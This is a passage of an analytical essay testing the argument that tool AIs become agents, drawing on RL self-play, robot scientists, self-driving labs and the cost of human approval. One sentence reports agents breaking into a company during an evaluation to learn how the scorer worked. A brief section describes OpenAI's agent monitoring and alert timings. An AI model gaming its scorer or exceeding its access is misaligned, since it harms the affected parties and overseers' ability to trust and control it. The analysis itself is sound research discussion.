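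Yu and colleagues found that at the beginning of training, the model almost never went back to check its earlier reasoning. Later it began to stop partway through a solution and reconsider a step. They describe this as a new way of reasoning that the model initially lacked. But the model may have seen people check their work in its pretraining text, and the rewards may have turned a very rare habit into a common one. In that case, imitation would deserve more of the credit and acting less.

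Practice can also narrow what a model tries, and engineers have had to adjust the training to keep it exploring. In early runs, the 16 answers to some problems became nearly identical, which left little for the training program to compare. This was partly due to a common safeguard that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word, usually to 20%. Under that limit, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a word at 0.9 can become almost certain. Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, and the model's answers became more varied. This change was one of a sequence of improvements, and it raised the AIME score from 36 to 38.

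Yu and colleagues complain that developers of the leading reasoning models conceal the key details, so outsiders can only roughly estimate how much of a model's training computation goes to this stage. Yu and colleagues' own system generates 8,192 answers per round, each at most 20,480 tokens long, for a total of up to 168 million tokens. At the rates given earlier, a model with N parameters takes 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it, so a thousand rounds would take at most about 1.3 trillion times N operations. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 60 trillion times N, so reinforcement learning would add about 2%. The share could be much larger at a company that trains for longer or generates many more answers.

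The amount of outside information is smaller still. A checker that reports only "right" or "wrong" supplies at most one bit per answer. Over a thousand rounds that comes to about 8 million bits, or one megabyte, roughly the size of a long novel in plain text. This fits Branwen's later view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that language models already have, and Barak's view that most of their ability comes from prediction. But the bit count doesn't settle whether they are right, because a program has learned to play Go better than any person using only the win or loss at the end of each game.

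### From human games to self-play

According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, AlphaGo reached about the level of a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. In self-play it encountered positions and tactics that did not appear in the human games.

As Branwen mentions in passing, the network got new data and a new objective at the same time. It was now trained to win instead of to match human moves. A network that imitates people perfectly will play about as well as they do, so the new objective alone could account for some of the gain. AlphaGo also chose moves to win, not to reach informative positions, and the games it learned from improved as its play did. The rules of Go provided a correct result for every game with very little computation.

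In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) revive this argument for language models and compare their approach to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play. They expect people to find it increasingly hard to write enough good problems for models to practise on. They add that if AI surpasses human intelligence, it may have little left to learn from problems written by humans. This is close to Branwen's step 1, but language models have already learned a great deal from human text, so the question is whether they need to choose their own data to improve further.

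### Discarding problems that teach nothing

Reinforcement learning for language models already includes a simple form of data selection. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As the model improves, it gets all 16 answers right on more problems, so less of each batch has any effect.

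Yu and colleagues deal with this by filtering. Their program draws more problems than it needs, has the model answer each one 16 times, and discards any problem with 0 or 16 right answers, continuing until the batch is full. A problem that the model solves half the time will almost always pass this filter. One that it solves 10% or 90% of the time will pass in about 81% of cases, and one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time will pass in only 15%. The filter therefore favors problems whose results are hard to predict, much as a rule based on expected information gain would, but it finds useful problems by having the model attempt them instead of predicting which ones will be useful.

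Adding the filter raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of the five changes that Yu and colleagues list. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reached 47 with the same pretrained model. The gain is impressive for such a simple rule, but its size is uncertain. The test has 30 problems, so eight points is only two or three problems. Yu and colleagues ran the test 32 times to even out luck in the model's answers, but repetition does not help if these particular problems happened to suit the model. They also added the filter last, and it might have contributed more or less without the other changes.

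Writing answers that the program then throws away takes time, but Yu and colleagues report that the filter didn't slow their training much overall, because each round has to wait for the longest answers anyway and the model needed fewer rounds. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes an openly released model for business use, reports that a more efficient version of the filter cut sampling time by 44% and the total time per training step by 53%. The filter's use in a released model shows that this kind of selection has moved beyond research experiments.

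The filter also removes problems the model might have learned the most from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that 16 answers to a hard problem often include no correct one, so the program discards the problem and trains mainly on those of medium difficulty. It proposes varying the number of answers. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 answers have a 15% chance of including a correct one, while 128 have a 72% chance. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard problems that pass it, which takes fewer than 30 lines of code.

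All of this supports step 1, since choosing data during training clearly helps here, but it supports step 2 much less. The filter is a fixed, untrained rule that doesn't look ahead and can pick only from problems that people collected. Selection is easier to justify here than in pretraining because the model has to write long answers anyway, and the results show, without further computation, which problems were useful to train on.

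### Problems a model writes for itself

Absolute Zero goes much further, because the model also writes the problems. Zhao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train one language model in two roles at once, as a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them.

Every task involves a program, an input and the program's output. The model may have to predict the output from the other two, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. For instance, the proposer might write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, along with the input [3, 1, 3]. The computer runs it and gets [1, 3]. A solver that has to find an input doesn't need to find the original list, because [1, 3] would also work and the computer can confirm it by running the program.

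Before a task goes to the solver, the computer checks that the program runs without errors and gives the same output when run twice. It also rejects programs that use certain software packages, such as those that could delete files. The designers therefore decide what kinds of task the model can propose and what its programs can access. In the terms used earlier, the model has a very long list of actions but cannot extend it.

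The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If the solver gets a task right in every attempt or in none, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the share of successful attempts. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, although the formula gives most to a task that the solver manages only once. Chance explains the difference. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and has a probability *p* of succeeding in each. A very hard task will often produce no success at all and earn nothing, so the average reward is

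(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^8,

which is highest when *p* is about 26%. A proposer that learns this rule well will aim for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

The training began with one trivial program that returns its input. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which has 7 billion parameters and had already trained heavily on code. Its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the final average is 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size trained with problems written by people.

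That earlier model, however, started from a different version of Qwen. The results are more mixed among models that had the same starting point. The table shows the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

| Starting model | Before this training | Best result with problems from people | With self-proposed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
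| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Self-proposed tasks gave a better result for one starting model and slightly worse results for the other two. Different teams trained the models in the middle column with different methods, and most used only coding problems or only mathematics, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of letting a model choose its own tasks. Still, it is notable that models trained without any human-written problems matched models trained on thousands of them. This suggests that self-proposed tasks can replace some human work, but it doesn't show that they make a model more intelligent than human-written problems would.

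Zhao and colleagues describe the method as using "zero data", but this applies only to the last stage of training, because the model had already learned to write programs from human text. Some of the gain in mathematics may also come from drawing out what the model already knew. An ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to follow instructions, scores 37.0 in mathematics, not far below the 39.1 that the coding version reached after practising on its own tasks. Larger models gained more from the method. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by about 13 for one with 14 billion. This fits Branwen's expectation that the advantage of choosing grows with scale, but three model sizes are not much evidence for a trend, and a larger model also has more existing ability to draw out.

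The Llama version occasionally wrote chains of reasoning that worried the researchers, who call this the "uh-oh moment" and recommend work on safer training. The tasks were programs, and the rewards depended only on correct answers and valid tasks, so nothing in this stage of training directly encouraged such reasoning. It may have come from Llama's original training text. But when no person reads the tasks a model sets itself, developers have fewer chances to notice unwanted reasoning.

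*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play for language models often improves results early but may then collapse, partly because the proposer's tasks are less varied than they seem. Even if a program requires each new batch to contain different tasks, the proposer can return to old ones a few batches later. It may also change the wording of a task without changing the reasoning needed to solve it, for example by replacing apples with oranges in an arithmetic problem.

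The comparison with active learning is weak in one respect. Each test in the salt experiment gave the learner a new fact, but a model that writes its own problems draws on what it has already learned. In Absolute Zero, new information comes only from the results of running programs. Without such a checker, letting the model choose its own problems can be nearly worthless. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes this problem in tasks such as interpreting a text, where no program can mark the answers. The model proposing tasks increasingly favours neat, familiar ones and neglects rare and demanding ones, such as interpreting subtle metaphors. It also can't measure how hard its tasks are, so they may swing between trivial and impossible.

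Even with a checker, a task can be difficult without being useful. A model could spend months on tricky programs that teach it nothing its developers care about. The most direct test would be to train a copy of the solver on some proposed tasks and see whether it gets better at other problems, but this takes a lot of extra computation. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead compares parameter changes, which takes less computation and resembles how some programs select pretraining text. The proposer gets a higher reward the more closely the change from learning its task matches the change that would make the solver better at a set of reference problems, so even a hard task earns little if it would shift the parameters in an unrelated direction.

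In the coding experiments, the reference problems are a fixed set with known solutions, which the proposer does not see. The model can invent its own exercises, but people have decided what the exercises are for, as with the selection of pretraining text.

These experiments are the closest that language models have come to what Branwen predicted, because they use reinforcement learning to train the model to pick its own data. But they came after the models had acquired most of their general ability, and they work best where a computer can check the answers, as does ordinary reinforcement learning. The growth in time horizons therefore fits with models learning from text how people act and then practising on checkable work that buyers wanted. Data choice made the practice more efficient, but nothing in this evidence suggests that models became agents because prediction required it.

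### Looking for information to finish a task

Branwen argues that systems become agents to learn better, but a system trained as an agent for some other purpose may also start looking for information because doing so helps with the task.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* contains two examples of this, though Branwen uses them for a different purpose. One is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the score alone. Nobody trained it to classify images, but it learned to recognise the objects that mattered for a high score and to predict what they would do. The other is someone's recollection of a panel discussion in which an audience member asked about exploration as a way of learning without labels. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and another panellist replied that a system rewarded for explaining the world better would start to explore by itself.

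Suppose a language model can open web pages before answering a question. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.05 for each page it opens. If it has a 60% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 90% chance after reading one page, its expected reward is 0.60 without reading and 0.85 with it. On an easier question, where reading would raise the chance only from 98% to 99%, it does better to answer at once, because reading would lower its expected reward from 0.98 to 0.94. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to read in the first case and answer at once in the second, without a formula for expected information gain or any mention of information in the reward.

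Unlike information gain, the resulting rule ignores facts that wouldn't change the answer. The system can also learn to take steps that have no immediate value, such as opening a table of contents to find the right chapter, because the final reward depends on the whole sequence. This is the strongest support for Branwen's claim that the methods that train agents can also teach a system to choose data. Long research tasks involve many such steps, and it is hard to write a greedy rule that scores every possible web page in advance.

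But what a search agent reads usually affects only the current task. The text of the page enters the model's context and helps it answer without changing the model's parameters, so the model may have to search again if someone asks a related question the next day. The model itself improves only if its developers later train it on what it found or how it searched. In Branwen's earlier example, by contrast, the videos that a program found on YouTube went on to train a classifier.

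Nothing naturally limits this kind of curiosity to the subjects an agent's designers had in mind, so the agent in the example may have a reason to look beyond the subject of the question. A student who wants a good mark can study the material or try to find out how the examiner marks, and a system rewarded by score has the same two options. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. After a brief independent investigation, METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

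## What happened when laboratories let machines choose experiments?

Laboratory work is a more direct test of Branwen's argument than language models are, because the answers are not already in the data. Each experiment uses materials and machine time and may take days, so a program that needs fewer experiments can save much more than it costs to run. A laboratory program also chooses from a known list of possible experiments, so an observer can check whether better choices led people to give it more power to act.

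### A robot that studied yeast

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that chose and ran experiments to find out what certain yeast genes do. Yeast makes three of its amino acids through a chain of chemical reactions, each of which needs an enzyme encoded by the yeast's genes. If a strain lacks one of these genes, the chain breaks, and the strain won't grow unless it is fed a chemical from beyond the break. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of a strain that failed to grow with the chemical chorismate but grew with prephenate. This suggests that the missing enzyme turns chorismate into prephenate.

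The robot had eight strains and could add one or two of nine chemicals in each experiment. That allowed 45 combinations per strain, or 360 possible experiments. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, running them all would have taken more than 180 days, so the researchers stopped each search after five rounds, or about ten days. They also wrote the model of the reactions and set the objective, which was to eliminate every hypothesis but the correct one as cheaply as possible. Each of the robot's hypotheses only matched a gene to an enzyme in that model.

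King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, describe the selection rule. For each possible experiment, the program estimates the total cost of the search if it runs that experiment next:

estimated cost = *C* + *p* × *c* × *J*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *J*₂.

Here *C* is the price of the experiment, *p* is the probability that the yeast grows, and *c* is the average price of the other experiments. *J*₁ is the estimated number of further experiments the robot would need if the yeast grows, and *J*₂ is the estimated number if it doesn't. The program calculates both estimates from the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses.

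Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and the other experiments cost £100 on average. An experiment that costs £50 would split the hypotheses into two groups of four. Separating four hypotheses takes two more experiments, so the estimated total cost is £250. Another experiment costs £10 but tests a single hypothesis. Seven times in eight it leaves seven hypotheses, which the program estimates will take three more experiments to separate, so the estimated total is £272.50. The rule picks the £50 experiment, but if that experiment cost £80, the rule would pick the £10 one.

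The cheapest series of experiments is too hard to compute in general, so the program examines only the next experiment in detail and uses a formula for everything after it. This gives it some of the benefit of looking ahead without searching through sequences of experiments.

King, Whelan and colleagues report that this rule cut costs threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredfold compared with random choice. The hundredfold figure depends heavily on one chemical. On the project's price list, the cheapest chemical costs 10 units and the most expensive costs 9,375. One in five of the possible experiments uses the most expensive chemical, and if the price of an experiment is the price of its chemicals, that chemical accounts for 89% of the average price. Choosing at random from only the experiments that don't use it would cut the average price almost eightfold,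 without any reasoning about genes. The threefold saving is therefore a better guide to what the robot gained by weighing information against price.

The researchers also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In a passage Craven quotes, they found no significant difference between the robot and the best person in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

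The first robot only rediscovered known facts. A successor investigated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes whose genes were unknown, and according to Craven it confirmed 12 that had no previous evidence. It made more than 6.6 million growth measurements in the process. King and colleagues had explained beforehand that they wanted such a machine because even a simple cell is so complicated that studying it requires both intelligent choices and very large numbers of experiments. Much of their £450,000 equipment budget went toward making that many experiments possible.

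### One round of Bayesian optimisation

The yeast robot could list every hypothesis in advance. Many laboratories instead need to find the best values for settings that vary continuously, such as mixture or temperature. They usually use Bayesian optimisation, in which a program fits a probabilistic model to past results and uses it to pick the next trial. If machines then run the trial and return the result without human help, the whole system is called a self-driving laboratory.

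Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction and has tried a few temperatures. The program fits a model that assumes similar temperatures give similar yields. For each untried temperature, the model gives a predicted yield, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is small near past trials and large far from them. A common selection rule then scores each temperature by its expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the next result would beat the best so far, *b*, where a result below *b* counts as zero:

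EI = (μ − *b*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ.

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*.

If the best yield so far is 70%, a temperature close to the one that produced it might have a predicted yield of 71% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Its expected improvement is 1.08 points. A temperature far from any earlier trial might have a predicted yield of 65% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its expected improvement is 1.98 points, so the program tries it first, despite the lower predicted yield. If the yield turns out to be 60%, the model lowers its predictions for that region and their standard deviations, and the temperature near the old best may have the higher expected improvement in the next round.

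This is greedy selection, but the rule still explores, because uncertainty raises the score.

In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) used a version that picks several experiments at once, and had it direct a robot that moved freely around a laboratory. The researchers chose the goal, a better catalyst for producing hydrogen from water using light, and gave the program ten variables to adjust. In eight days, the robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. Testing every combination of ten variables with only three settings each would have taken 59,049 experiments, or almost two years at the same rate.

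The sixfold improvement is relative to the starting mixtures, so it doesn't measure how much the selection rule contributed. A robot that tried 688 random mixtures would probably have improved on the starting ones too. Machines also speed up research in ways unrelated to choosing experiments. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, describes a system that can make and measure an estimated 216 thin-film devices in a working day. A laboratory would gain the same speed if it followed a list of experiments fixed in advance.

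### How much does the choice itself save?

To isolate the effect of letting a program choose experiments, researchers have to run the same search twice, once with the program choosing and once with some other method. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such comparisons in 111 studies and found them in about 40%. It reports the results as acceleration factors. If random choice takes 60 experiments to reach a given result and the program takes 10, the factor is 6.

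The 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The researchers conclude that self-driving laboratories reach top results about six times faster than random sampling, but only 19 of the factors come from comparisons with random sampling. Sorting the factors by what each program was compared with shows less uniform results. The table leaves out one comparison between random choice and a person.

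| The program competed against | Number of comparisons | Median factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Experiments spread evenly in advance | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another selection program | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| A person | 1 | 1.3 | |

Some of the highest factors may be misleading. One laboratory ran 150 evenly spread experiments on light-emitting nanoparticles, trained its program on the results, and after four more rounds got a better result than any of the 150. The listed factor of 37.5 appears to be 150 divided by 4, but the program needed the first 150 experiments to do so well in four rounds. Another laboratory, which tested the toughness of small printed structures, is listed with factors of both 18 and 56 because the factor depends on how good a result must be to count as success.

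Most of the comparisons also took place on a computer. Adesiji and colleagues class only seven of the 33 as separate physical experiments. In 19 others, the program picked from a table of finished experiments and looked up the result. This takes little work, and the best answer is known in advance, but the program can pick only settings that somebody has already tried. The highest factor, 100, comes from a simulated search for better metal films, based on a model fitted to real experiments.

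Random search provides a baseline that is easy to calculate. If a fraction *s* of all settings would succeed, the chance that *n* random experiments all miss is (1 − *s*)^*n*. For an even chance of at least one success, random search needs 14 experiments when 5% of settings are good enough and 139 when 0.5% are. A program can therefore save few experiments when good settings are common but many when they are very rare, provided that poor results give some hint of where to look. The same condition limited active learning in theory.

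The size of the improvement also depends on the material. If the best possible result is only 1.2 times the typical one, no method of choosing experiments can beat random search by more than about 20%. Adesiji and colleagues found advantages of 10% to 20% in studies of the printed structures and a 23-fold advantage in finding top catalysts for splitting water. The advantage usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because random search kept finding better settings while the program had few left to find.

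They also suggest that programs gain more when there are more variables to adjust, which would support Branwen's claim that choosing helps more on harder tasks. But the pattern is loose. The two largest factors came from problems with four and six variables, and the two problems with ten variables gave factors of only 8 and 15.

The most informative comparison with people is a study by Shields and colleagues, which Adesiji and colleagues describe. Fifty expert chemists and a Bayesian optimisation program each tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable variables. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the program's. By the fifteenth, the program had overtaken their average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The chemists started with some knowledge of chemistry that the program lacked, but the program made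 better use of the results once there were enough of them.

### Choosing crystals by calculation

In 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that searches for stable crystals. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Physicists can estimate this energy with density functional theory, but each calculation takes a lot of computing time, and the number of possible crystals is enormous. According to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which describes GNoME, about 20,000 crystals known from experiments counted as stable under these calculations, and simple computer searches had raised the number to 48,000. Earlier machine-learning models had predicted stability poorly.

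GNoME works in rounds. A neural network predicts the energies of many candidate crystals, and the system greedily selects those that look most likely to be stable and runs physics calculations on them. The results become training data for the next network. People set the objective and the methods for generating candidates.

The paper credits this process with the first models that predict stability accurately. That fits Branwen's first step, since a predictor improved by learning from examples that its earlier versions had picked. But each round also gave the network more data. Measuring how much of the improvement came from choice would require comparing the network with one trained on equally many crystals picked at random. Choice probably did matter, because nearly all random candidates would be unstable in obvious ways and so make poor training data.

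GNoME's active learning gets its answers from a physics calculation, so more of it can't reveal errors in that calculation, but laboratory experiments can. When researchers at Berkeley tried to make crystals from databases of such calculations, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced a simpler compound instead. The calculation had wrongly rated the simpler compound as highly unstable, though chemists had made it many times before.

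### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The Berkeley experiments took place in the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave the lab 57 target compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to calculations. The corrected paper reports that the lab made 36 of them in 17 days.

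Recipes from passive learning accounted for 30 of the 36 successes. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it, on the principle that similar compounds need similar ingredients. A second model, also trained on published work, picked the temperature.

The active-learning program took over only if no recipe produced a sample that was more than half target compound. It was based on the assumption that powders react two at a time, and it recorded every such reaction it observed. If a new recipe would pass through the same intermediate compounds as an old one, the program could predict the rest of the reaction and skip the experiment. This sometimes removed up to 80% of the possible recipes. Among those left, it gave priority to recipes whose intermediates would release a lot of energy when they turned into the target. In one case, it found a route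 in which the last step released almost ten times as much energy as before, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The program improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the published recipes had failed to make. It attempted only targets for which those recipes had done badly, so six successes may understate its ability. It looks several steps ahead in the chemistry within a recipe, but it doesn't choose experiments to inform later ones, so it is mostly greedy in the sense that matters for Branwen's second step.

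The paper originally presented the products as new materials, and other chemists objected. Leeman, Liu and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the laboratory had misread many of its results. The calculations describe ordered crystals, in which each kind of atom has its own fixed positions. In real samples, similar metals often share positions at random, and X-ray patterns may not clearly distinguish the two forms. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

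In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the laboratory's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper counts a target as made whether the sample is ordered or partly disordered. The corrected results therefore support the claim that the laboratory could usually make its targets, but Szymanski and colleagues no longer claim that those materials were discoveries.

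The dispute matters for active learning because a program that chooses its own experiments also relies on its own reading of the results. If it mistakes a known compound for a new one, it stops looking. Misreading one result in a fixed series of experiments produces one wrong entry, but a program that adapts may base its next several choices on the mistake. Szymanski and colleagues say that the automatic analysis reliably identified the main compound in a sample, which guided the choice of recipes, but was less reliable for mixtures.

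### AlphaFold and the experiments other people chose

AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, is the best-known scientific success of machine learning. It chose none of the experiments it learned from, and in Karnofsky's terms it is a tool. It was trained largely on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which researchers have contributed protein structures since 1971.

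This is strong evidence against the claim that the best predictors must be agents, but weaker evidence against the claim that choosing data matters, because people had chosen those experiments over several decades. Duraisamy (2025) notes in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that determining a single protein structure by crystallography can take months and cost thousands of dollars. The archive held well over 100,000 structures when DeepMind used it. Even at $2,000 each, 100,000 structures would have cost $200 million. Biologists chose the proteins one at a time, usually picking ones that looked important or resembled ones they already understood.

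The researchers whose protein structures were used to train AlphaFold had not chosen them for that purpose. Many picked a protein because it was involved in a disease or formed crystals easily. A selection rule designed for AlphaFold would have led to different choices, and might have favored unfamiliar shapes over the hundredth variant of a common enzyme. Nobody knows how much smaller an archive built that way could have been. The existing archive was good enough, which suggests that a learner can do very well with data chosen by others for other reasons, as long as there is plenty of it and it covers the subject.

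Duraisamy argues that a system trained on static data can learn only which things occur together, and that knowledge of what happens when someone changes something "must be actively acquired through interaction with the world or a reliable causal model". This is true of purely observational data, but records of experiments also include what people changed and what happened next. For example, someone can learn what a drug does by reading the report of a randomised trial, without having treated a patient.

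The published recipes the A-Lab started from are also records of interventions. They were enough for 30 targets, and the laboratory's own experiments became useful when the recipes were not enough. Active learning is likely to matter most for questions on which people have not yet accumulated such records.

### Language models in charge of the laboratory

Each program described so far chooses among experiments of one kind. Since 2023, researchers have also connected language models to laboratory equipment. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, lists Coscientist as a pioneer because it could research, design and carry out a chemical reaction on its own. The survey also mentions Robin, which proposed a new use for an existing drug.

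Wei and colleagues sort scientific AI into levels. A model at the lowest level is a non-agentic "oracle" that answers questions inside a project run by people. A system at the next level carries out set stages of the work, such as a series of experiments, toward a goal people give it. Systems at the third level, where they place Coscientist and Robin, also form their own hypotheses and carry out the whole research cycle with little human help.

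They describe the ideal for this third level with a formula in which the system chooses actions that maximise the total expected information gain about its hypotheses over an endless series of steps, with later gains counting for less. This lookahead closely resembles the conclusion of Branwen's second step. But the formula describes a perfect scientific agent, and a language model that can complete a cycle of research does not necessarily choose the most informative experiments. The yeast robot of 2004 came closer to the formula in one respect, because it calculated how much each experiment would narrow its list of hypotheses.

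The formula could also reward trivial questions. Wei and colleagues let the system change its own set of hypotheses as it goes. A system that picks its own questions and gets credit for every answer could do well by measuring the exact weight of each grain in a bag of sand. The yeast robot's designers prevented this by choosing the question themselves. A language model may avoid trivial questions because its training text reflects what scientists consider worth asking, but then its criteria for what matters come from passive learning.

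A language model probably has its greatest advantage at the start of a search. The 50 chemists were ahead of Bayesian optimisation for the first few experiments because they knew roughly which conditions tend to work, and much of that knowledge is in print. A model trained on the literature could make similar guesses, as the A-Lab's simpler models did. It could also choose the ten variables worth adjusting, a decision that Bayesian optimisation leaves to people. Once results accumulate, Bayesian optimisation has the advantage because it tracks uncertainty exactly, and a language model can run it as a program. A fair test would give a language model and Bayesian optimisation the same variables and budget, and score the early and late rounds separately.

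### Did better choices lead to wider powers?

Branwen's argument implies that designers who want better data will face pressure to give their systems more freedom to act. Laboratory papers provide a partial check, because they describe what each system was allowed to do and often why.

A system can become much better at choosing experiments without any change in what it is allowed to do. In one study that Adesiji and colleagues list, three programs searched the same table of printed structures with the same four variables. They differed mainly in the statistical model behind their predictions, and they outperformed random choice by factors of 2, 4 and 8.

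Designers who did widen the range of actions usually gave other reasons. Burger and colleagues wanted a robot that could use ordinary laboratory instruments, because materials research involves so many kinds of sample and measurement that automating each instrument separately is difficult. Their robot could do far more physically than most laboratory machines, but the program directing it set only ten variables. King and colleagues planned to let their second robot use about 500 chemicals instead of about 50. They wanted it to discover something new, which it couldn't do by studying only a small part of the cell that biologists already understood.

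The A-Lab comes closest to what Branwen predicted. Of the 17 targets it clearly failed to make, 11 needed reactions that were too slow under its standard conditions. A chemist would have reground the powder, or heated it for longer or to a higher temperature, but the program's list of actions didn't include those steps, so no selection rule could have found those recipes. When the researchers did this by hand, they made two more of the targets. Szymanski and colleagues propose to let the system regrind samples, heat them in several stages and use more ingredients. The need for better experiments therefore does create pressure to widen a system's powers, but here those powers only cover laboratory steps such as grinding and heating, and engineers decide whether to add them.

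Language models can take a much wider range of actions, including searching for information and planning whole projects. In their survey, Wei and colleagues attribute the models' appeal to their taking over scientists' work, so that people direct research instead of carrying it out. This is Branwen's economic argument applied to laboratories. Better experiment choice does not seem to have been the main reason for adopting the models.

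Wei and colleagues still expect scientists to manage the set of tools that such an agent can use. A system would design its own instruments and methods, and so extend its own list of actions, only at their fourth and highest level, which they describe as a future prospect. Their formula for that level rewards the system for the power and scope of the new questions it could then ask, so it would gain powers in order to learn.

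## Can a tool keep the gain and still compete with agents?

The laboratory programs chose experiments well while engineers kept control of what the machines could do. A cautious company could go further and have a person approve every choice. The system would rank the possible experiments, and someone would pick one and run it. Karnofsky proposed much the same arrangement in 2012.

Requiring human approval doesn't reduce what a learner gains by choosing its data. The selection rule receives the same results in the same order, so a program that needs a sixth as many experiments as random choice still needs only a sixth. But the company loses time waiting for approval, and whether competition drives out tools, as step 4 of Branwen's argument claims, depends largely on how much time it loses.

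### What approval costs

If a step takes time *t* and its review takes time *r*, reviewing every step makes the work take 1 + *r*/*t* times as long. The table applies this to five cases, with assumed review times.

| Work | Time per step | Delay for review | Total time compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory batch | 24 hours | 30 minutes | 1.02 times |
| Same batch, ready at 6 p.m. and reviewed from 9 a.m. | 24 hours | 15.5 hours | 1.65 times |
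| Experiments by a fast robot | 17 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.8 times |
| Software step | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 times |
| Software step, one in 50 reviewed | 10 seconds | 0.6 seconds on average | 1.06 times |

A laboratory that runs day-long batches has time for a person to review its experiments, provided the reviewer is there when the results come in. Burger and colleagues' mobile robot averaged one experiment every 17 minutes, so some laboratories already work too fast for a person to approve each experiment. But that robot's program picked several experiments at once, and a person could have approved them as a group.

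Tools have a much harder time competing with agents in software. An agent needs 2.8 hours for 1,000 ten-second steps. If a person reviews each step, the job takes 11 hours, and the reviewer spends more than eight of them reading. Few buyers would want that, since most got the agent to save work. Competition should therefore remove people first from jobs made up of many short steps, such as trading and programming, and last from jobs where each step is slow or hard to undo, such as a clinical trial.

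In the last row of the table, people review only one step in 50 and the delay almost disappears, but then something other than a person has to decide which steps need review.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) outlines how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take 360 steps in that hour. People have moved from approving actions beforehand to checking some of them afterwards, as the calculation would predict for software. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, while a person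 reviewing every step would add 300% to the time.

### What YouTube gained

Branwen's main commercial example of a tool being replaced by an agent is YouTube's recommender, which went from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Minmin Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the technical source. Nobody could approve each list of videos that YouTube recommends, because viewers expect the list immediately.

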